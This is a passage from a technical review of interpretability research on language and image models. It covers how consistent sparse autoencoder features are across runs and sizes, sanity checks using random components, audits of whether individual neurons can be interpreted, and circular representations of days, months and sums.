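This is consistent with the 42%, because an average can be high even when many matches are poor. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Nelson and colleagues used the same kind of average and found 0.81 for the standard SAE on Pythia-160M, although the overlap in active latents between runs was only 40%. Allowing negative strengths, without their other changes, raised the average to 0.87 and the overlap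 to 63%, but slightly increased the reconstruction error.

In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had learned little. Agreement between runs rose with recovery of the true directions, which supports using agreement to estimate recovery when the true directions are unknown. However, the SAEs in this test had the right number of latents, and TopK had the right number of active ones. Agreement is a weaker guide in cases like the merged unit, where every run can make the same mistake.

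In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%. Most latents had a match in nearly every other SAE, a smaller group had matches in almost none, and few fell in between.

The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and their labels more often described surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels but only 11% of the stable latents' labels. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the stable latents fired only about two and a half times as often.

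Gerasimov and colleagues built a more consistent SAE by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with the latents that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction. Other groups have made SAEs more consistent by tying latents to typical activations, by assigning them to groups with set firing frequencies, or by training the SAE on text the model generated.

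### Smaller and larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested completeness with *SAE stitching*, which moves latents from a large SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

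Suppose the small SAE leaves an error vector $r$ on some activation. Adding a latent with strength $f$ and a direction $d$ of length one changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r\cdot d).$$

If the small SAE missed this part of the activation completely, $r\cdot d$ equals $f$ and the error falls by $f^2$. If it had already reconstructed this part, $r\cdot d$ is zero and the error rises by $f^2$, because the stitched SAE adds the part twice.

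Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. When they added latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, some reduced the error and others increased it. The 657 *novel* latents, whose directions had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the small SAE, tended to reduce it. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the small SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the small SAE's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

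The researchers call the remaining latents *reconstruction* latents. These mostly overlapped with latents in the small SAE, and adding them raised the error unless the overlapping latents were removed at the same time. The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, each time adding the novel latents and then swapping in the rest. They found novel latents at every stage, so each smaller SAE had been incomplete.

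Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if combining them. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to describe each of the 49,152 directions.

One of the 49,152 latents fires on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE writes its direction approximately as

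$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx g_1 m_{\text{science}} + g_2 m_{\text{famous people}} + g_3 m_{\text{German}} + g_4 m_{\text{astronomy}} + g_5 m_{\text{electricity}} + g_6 m_{\text{capital E}},$$

where each $m$ is the direction of a meta-latent and each $g$ a positive number. The first five parts concern Einstein himself, and the last concerns the spelling of the name. If the decomposition is right, someone who steers with this latent also pushes the model slightly towards words that begin with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini received only the labels of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

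However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so a typical rebuilt direction would have a similarity of about 0.74 with the original. The part left over may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and a network that stores facts about Einstein in particular needs some such part. Shared components could also appear even if the features are separate. In the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words had overlapping directions even though each word was a separate feature by construction. A meta-SAE trained on those directions would probably also find common parts. The experiment shows that the Einstein latent's direction has interpretable structure, but not whether the model uses Einstein as one unit or assembles it from several.

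Even so, these results make it unlikely that training ever larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of units. A small dictionary misses some information, and the extra latents in a large one mix new information with finer or combined versions of old latents. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advise trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

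### SAEs with random parts

One control replaces the trained language model with an untrained one. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and others found in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produce latents with plausible labels. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own starting vector, so its activations carry information about the text, and an SAE can learn a latent that fires on particular words. A plausible label therefore shows that a latent tracks something in the text, but not that the language model learned to represent it.

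Other controls keep the trained model and restrict the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial output directions. Training can change when a latent fires, but not what it writes.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random input directions. Training can change what a latent writes and the threshold at which it fires.
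- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each output direction move, as long as its similarity to its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

All had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. These are the scores for one design, BatchTopK, with 160 active latents on average:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
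| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection, best single latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Concept detection, best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The detection tests pick the latents that best separate texts with and without a labelled property, such as positive sentiment, and train a probe on them. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, it copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In a fourth test, GPT-4o-mini used a latent's label to predict which passages activate that latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

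No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study comes close to fully trained SAEs on every test, so their claim that the baselines match them goes too far. Their headline comparison takes its detection score from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen one. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

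The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $t$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. It can thus have a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these latents have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, which is correct, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for only about 0.31, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

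The label and detection tests depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both versions of the decoder baseline train the encoder freely, so their firing patterns aren't random. The frozen encoder's firing patterns are random, and only about 30% of its latents had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. In the editing test, a change that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success on the target fact with preservation of the others. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

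The detection scores are the strongest evidence against the benchmarks. An SAE with random input directions scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one. Among 73,728 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good detection score is only weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered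 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This result is another case of good reconstruction without recovery, though the problem is probably harder than the one a language model poses. The compressed-sensing estimate $K\log(N/K)$ is about 102 here, so 100 dimensions are barely enough even with known directions. The ranking of designs also varies between studies. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, Matryoshka SAEs had the worst recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' tests but the best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier tests, which used a different measure and different training settings.

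### What the replies can answer

Dictionaries trained from different seeds may disagree because they are equally valid descriptions of the same structure, just as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they covered in one run was a good approximation of the one they covered in others. The same was true in a synthetic test where the true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. This could account for much of the disagreement between seeds and some of the disagreement between sizes. The agreement is fairly loose, though, because the shared subspace has an effective size of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Accepting this explanation also means giving up the claim that single latents are the model's units, at least in that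 subspace. And it doesn't help with the random controls, since a random dictionary can describe the same space too.

Korznikov and colleagues explain the control results differently, arguing that the usual metrics are too weak to tell a good dictionary from a poor one. They criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but don't conclude that SAEs have failed. The results of Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that the metrics are weak, since SAEs with few closely matching latents got similar scores. Weak metrics can't explain the poor recovery of known synthetic features or the disagreement between seeds, which researchers measured on the directions themselves. If the metrics are weak, the case for SAEs is weaker too, because much of it rests on reconstruction and on labels that predict when latents fire.

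An SAE can be useful even if its decomposition isn't unique. Paulo and Belrose describe it as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating its latents as one valid approximate decomposition among several. The survey also recommends reporting stability across seeds and testing by intervention whether removing a latent removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. This approach addresses the results on seeds and sizes well if a researcher wants to explain or change one behaviour and can test the latent directly. It addresses the random controls only where the trained SAE beats a random one at the task.

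A single dictionary is a poor source for an auditor who wants a complete list of what a model represents. If the auditor searches it for signs of deception and finds none, a different seed might have produced a dictionary that contains them. Training more SAEs would help, but only slowly. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the share of latents unique to one run was still about 35% after nine runs, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero.

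## Audits of individual neurons

Unlike SAE latents, neurons don't depend on a researcher's choice of seed or dictionary size, so two teams auditing the same model examine the same neurons. Studying neurons directly also avoids reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from neurons because most seemed impossible to understand, but since late 2025 several groups have re-examined whether that is true.

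These audits bear on three questions that people often confuse: whether we can predict from a short description when a neuron fires, whether a model needs only a few of its neurons on any given input, and whether neurons are the units the network computes with. A neuron could fire only on the word "Colorado" and still have no important effect on the output, and ten easily described neurons could together do a job that none of them does alone.

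### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the early evidence came from the image classifier Inception v1. In 2019 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread across neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They published it in *Zoom In* (2020) as an example of superposition. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

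Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022 that polysemanticity seemed especially severe in language models and that the failure to understand MLP layers was a major obstacle. In the blind test by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. The same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

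A poor rating is not evidence of superposition by itself, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give a small example. A model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is

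$$\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though superposition is impossible with only one neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

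### Circuits built from neurons

In November 2025 researchers at the AI research lab Transluce reported that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "have" and not "has". They measured $m$, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They then ranked the neurons by estimated influence on $m$, kept the top few, and set every other neuron to its average activation over a dataset. This gives two measures:

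$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(C)$ the value when only the circuit runs normally, $m(\overline{C})$ the value when everything except the circuit runs normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value when every unit is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully averaged model scores them equally. If the circuit alone preserves 3.8 points of that gap, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the rest of the model preserves only 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

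About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has about 459,000 neurons at every position.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. First, many had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' own activations. Those coordinates are axes of the residual stream, and circuits built from them needed about a hundred times as many units as circuits built from the activations. Second, the usual method for ranking units, integrated gradients, can be noisy in deep models. It estimates a unit's influence by averaging slopes over several steps between two inputs, and with it neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE latents. A newer method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It holds each nonlinear operation fixed at its current value, so that the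 model becomes linear for that one input and a single pass gives every unit's influence. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons, and they computed the final scores by running the original model.

The hundredfold difference is good evidence that the neuron axes are special, since the axes of the stream are close to an arbitrary set of directions. But the verb test is narrow, because the two hundred neurons only determine the choice between "have" and "has" while the rest of the model supplies its average contribution, including whatever signals that a verb is due. The test also doesn't require anyone to know what a neuron means. To study meaning, Arora and colleagues used prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer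 by steering those sets.

### A second look at Inception v1

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026 and describes it as informal and as a working hypothesis. He argues that he and others had misread the classic examples. No later neuron in Inception v1 reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly hidden. He never saw another circuit of that shape and knows of none in print. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cat faces and car fronts turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

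Cammarata's experiments are more informative than the rereading. In the original Inception v1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest networks had coarser neurons. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that unrelated things share a neuron because the network has too few, since the smallest networks should then have had the most neurons that mix unrelated things.

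This is a fair test of the superposition account for one family of image classifiers, and the account did badly. The implications for language models are less clear. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, neurons shared features only when the features were rare enough, and text probably contains far more rare features than labelled photographs do.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, including its messy layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They too had spread to related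 features.

Explanations of this kind are hard to trust because people can, with a little ingenuity, connect almost any two topics in three steps. Observing how the neuron develops is a partial safeguard, because the order of the stages is recorded. A better safeguard would be to give raters some contexts from the same neuron and some from randomly paired neurons, and see whether they find connections equally easily in both.

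### The audit of Qwen3-32B

A gated neuron often activates positively on one kind of text and negatively on another, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a *pole*. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

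Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend heavily on what one counts. The weak activations of a neuron for Donald Trump include MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Those of a neuron for the Titanic include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool had assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated functions. The tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small.

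The median of 0 out of 14 and the later 90% aren't directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues included weak activations in their samples, didn't treat the two signs as separate units, and studied a one-layer model. Better tools and different models may account for much of the improvement, but the test has also become easier.

An audit of strong activations can't rule out superposition either. Many of the shared neurons in the absolute-value toy networks would appear to have one main function, because a single feature dominated their strongest activations.

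The essay had a mixed reception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a label for every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

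### Ablating, describing and simulating neurons

The technical companion to the essay, by Tigges and colleagues, has more controlled tests. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A *shared expert* also processes every token.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues first kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations across each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The effect on the model's capabilities isn't negligible, though they call it modest. If loss falls as the twentieth root of training compute, roughly the rate that early scaling studies found, the resulting model is comparable to one trained with a little over half the compute.

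In the toy network where features A and B shared a neuron, the neuron responded weakly to B and a large output weight made up for it, so zeroing weak activations would destroy B. If the large model relied heavily on this kind of superposition, removing nine tenths of the activations should have done much more harm. However, a feature that matters on one token in a million could still depend on weak activations, because losing it would hardly change the average loss.

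Tigges and colleagues next examined each neuron's strong firings, tracing which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons it affected. They grouped firings with similar causes and effects into *modes*. A neuron that fires on several kinds of text can have a single mode if the causes and effects are similar each time. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second mode for "tornado", a word with the same ending. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

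Finally, AI agents investigated the neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language, and the researchers tested how much a reader could do with these:

- *Detection.* A language model received a description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The language model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, inserted the predicted values, and measured how much of the damage these repaired. The answer was 73% of what was repairable. If ablation did 10 units of damage and the best possible repair was 8, a typical description would have repaired about 5.8.
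- *Synthesis.* From the description, the language model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests. A random passage seldom has anything to do with Colorado, so even a description that is too broad, such as "American places", might pass. Simulation is harder because the predictions have to fall on the right tokens with about the right strength, and the score depends on their effect on the model. Passing the synthesis test shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but the neuron could still have an undiscovered second role.

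None of the three figures shows that neurons are better than other directions through the same space. Showing that requires a control that runs the same analysis on random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of a layer's neurons. If these also come out with one or two modes, the small number of modes is a product of the analysis. Tigges and colleagues include such baselines in their work on modes, but the 95% and 73% are scores for neurons alone. Korznikov and colleagues got poor labels for SAE latents with random input directions, which is some indirect evidence that random directions would do worse than neurons.

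### What a neuron writes

All these descriptions are based on when a neuron fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start instead from what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the same vector. They translate this vector into words with a tool called the J-lens, and test their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

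Their clearest example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on prompts about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

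Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure excludes neurons that contribute to different concepts on different tokens, such as the John neuron, which takes part in recalling a piece of software and in recalling an evangelist. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes the standard superposition view as the view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features depending on the context. The John neuron fits that description if the features are the program and the evangelist, but not if the feature is the name, so the 1% figure settles less of the argument than it first appears to.

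Shone and Dunlap also looked at two older objections. One was that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved across most layers. The other objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read how the model recalled it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) covers the use of neurons as detectors and steering vectors.

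The *Neuron Persona Library* reports a cruder experiment on all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. For each neuron, it added a large multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and asked the model "Who are you?", once with a positive multiple and once with a negative one. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Adding a positive multiple of one layer 7 neuron's vector made it answer that it was a smallpox virus. The largest added vectors were 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, presumably far more than one neuron ever adds in normal use. A random vector of that length might also produce strange personas, so these replies are weak evidence about what the neurons ordinarily do.

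### How many neurons a token needs

The 2.9% figure came from a single model. In November 2026 a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). They let the loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were *dense*, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP layer.

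In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
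| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the rise per layer is about sixfold.

These counts don't conflict with the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues. Choosing between two forms of a verb takes far less of the model than predicting every possible next token nearly as well as before, and Arora and colleagues left the average contribution of the other neurons in place. But anyone who hopes to understand a model's whole computation by reading neurons would need more than a quarter of a million of them to fully account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

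The share for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and did not count its neurons in their figure of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. When all the neurons were ranked together, 12% were enough.

Another objection is that the router can make neurons look specialised, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If one expert receives mostly punctuation from computer code, its neurons will all seem to specialise in code, however the work is divided among them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens they normally received. The group then sorted the same tokens into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that ignores the router.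 The neurons looked almost as selective within those clusters, so much of the apparent selectivity in these two models comes from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the objection may not apply there. The group also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

### Whether the network computes with neurons

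The audits give good evidence that most neurons can be described when they fire strongly. The evidence for sparsity is more mixed, because larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Neither result settles whether neurons are the units of the computation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition by comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions, so a model could have it in one place and not in another.

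Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She believes that a well-trained transformer, at or near its full capacity, compresses features in this way in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, because thousands of neurons in every layer write to the same few thousand dimensions. She also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that using neurons to correct the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Finally, she cites Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a language model's MLP weights into components and found fewer active components than neurons.

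The evidence from toy networks partly supports her. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network shared its neurons only after they changed the loss, and the guaranteed constructions need very wide layers. But the absolute-value networks shared neurons under ordinary training, and used some neurons to cancel the errors of others. The count of components is suggestive but not conclusive, because a method biased toward few components might merge some that are separate in the network.

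Linsefors has to explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. One possible answer, which fits what Shone and Dunlap found, is that each fact corresponds to a combination of neurons. A thousand neurons form nearly half a million pairs, and a neuron can keep the same meaning in every pair it belongs to. If so, single neurons can be read, but each fact is stored in a group of them. Small groups of neurons also carried out the steps from city to state that Arora and colleagues found.

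Compression in the stream would cause a problem even for an auditor with perfect labels. The direct connection from an earlier neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is proportional to

$$w_{\text{in},j}\cdot w_{\text{out},i},$$

with a similar term for the later neuron's gate. When hundreds of thousands of neurons share a few thousand dimensions, most pairs overlap somewhat whether or not they have anything to do with each other. Turner and colleagues use the name *interference weights* for connections like these, which are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Two components that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them, and it will look as if one drives the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens. The weights alone therefore don't show which neurons work together. One has to run the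 model on text and watch.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that the choice of text then becomes important. One of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. The 2.9% is an average, and the 95% is for telling a neuron's passages from random ones. If the Colorado neuron's rare mode had concerned something dangerous instead of tornadoes, a description written from its usual firings would have left it out, and both scores would have been nearly the same.

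## Circles and curved surfaces in activation space

A neuron or SAE latent can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation. So if a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, no single neuron or latent corresponds to the whole feature.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Real activations never fit this definition exactly, so they measured how closely a two-dimensional cloud of points fits it. They rotated the cloud through every angle and recorded the lowest mutual information between its two coordinates, which is how much knowing one narrows down the other. On a circle this never drops to zero, because knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical ones. They also looked for the thin straight band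 that contains the most points. If two features are never active together, one coordinate is zero whenever the other is not, so such a band can hold a large share of the cloud.

The researchers used SAEs to find candidate features. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing a circle with only two latents, because both would have to be active for most points. It favours many latents, each pointing at a different part of the circle, so neighbouring latents have similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two measurements. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Few other groups were easy to interpret, and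 the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had missed features like these or the models had few of them.

As in the toy models of Prieto and colleagues, finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has the circles, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar problems about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday problems and 125 of the month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143.

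Engels and colleagues therefore intervened on the two better models. They fitted a projection that places the days around a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on its angle. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the points shifted along the circle towards the next day, so positions between the days also have meaning.

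### Adding months in base ten

These interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model works out "three days after Friday" by moving three steps around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses a less direct method for such sums. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

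They trained small subspaces for swap tests like those of Geiger and colleagues. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting-month subspace changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping an answer subspace worked instead. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at that layer. But at the position where the model produces its answer, the circle for the resulting month or day appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

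The most convincing tests moved activations between different tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying from a month question into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the same test gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of these errors come from converting the number back to a month.

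The sums themselves turn out to lie on circles. For a sum $n$, the model has a representation of

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the sum is 22, the circle with period 2 indicates that it is even, and the one with period 10 indicates that it ends in 2. Circles with longer periods separate 22 from 12 or 32.

A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, performs most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron fires periodically and writes to the circle that has the same period. No single neuron gives the remainder after division by five, but the vectors from the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points to the remainder. Someone could therefore describe each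 neuron correctly and still miss the quantity that the group computes.

The study covers one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge these circles to ten times their usual size to steer the answer by moving points around them, so later layers may also use information that the circles don't contain. Still, the transfers between tasks are strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add on the calendar circles, and they limit what we can infer from the earlier interventions on similar models.

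### Counting characters along a curve

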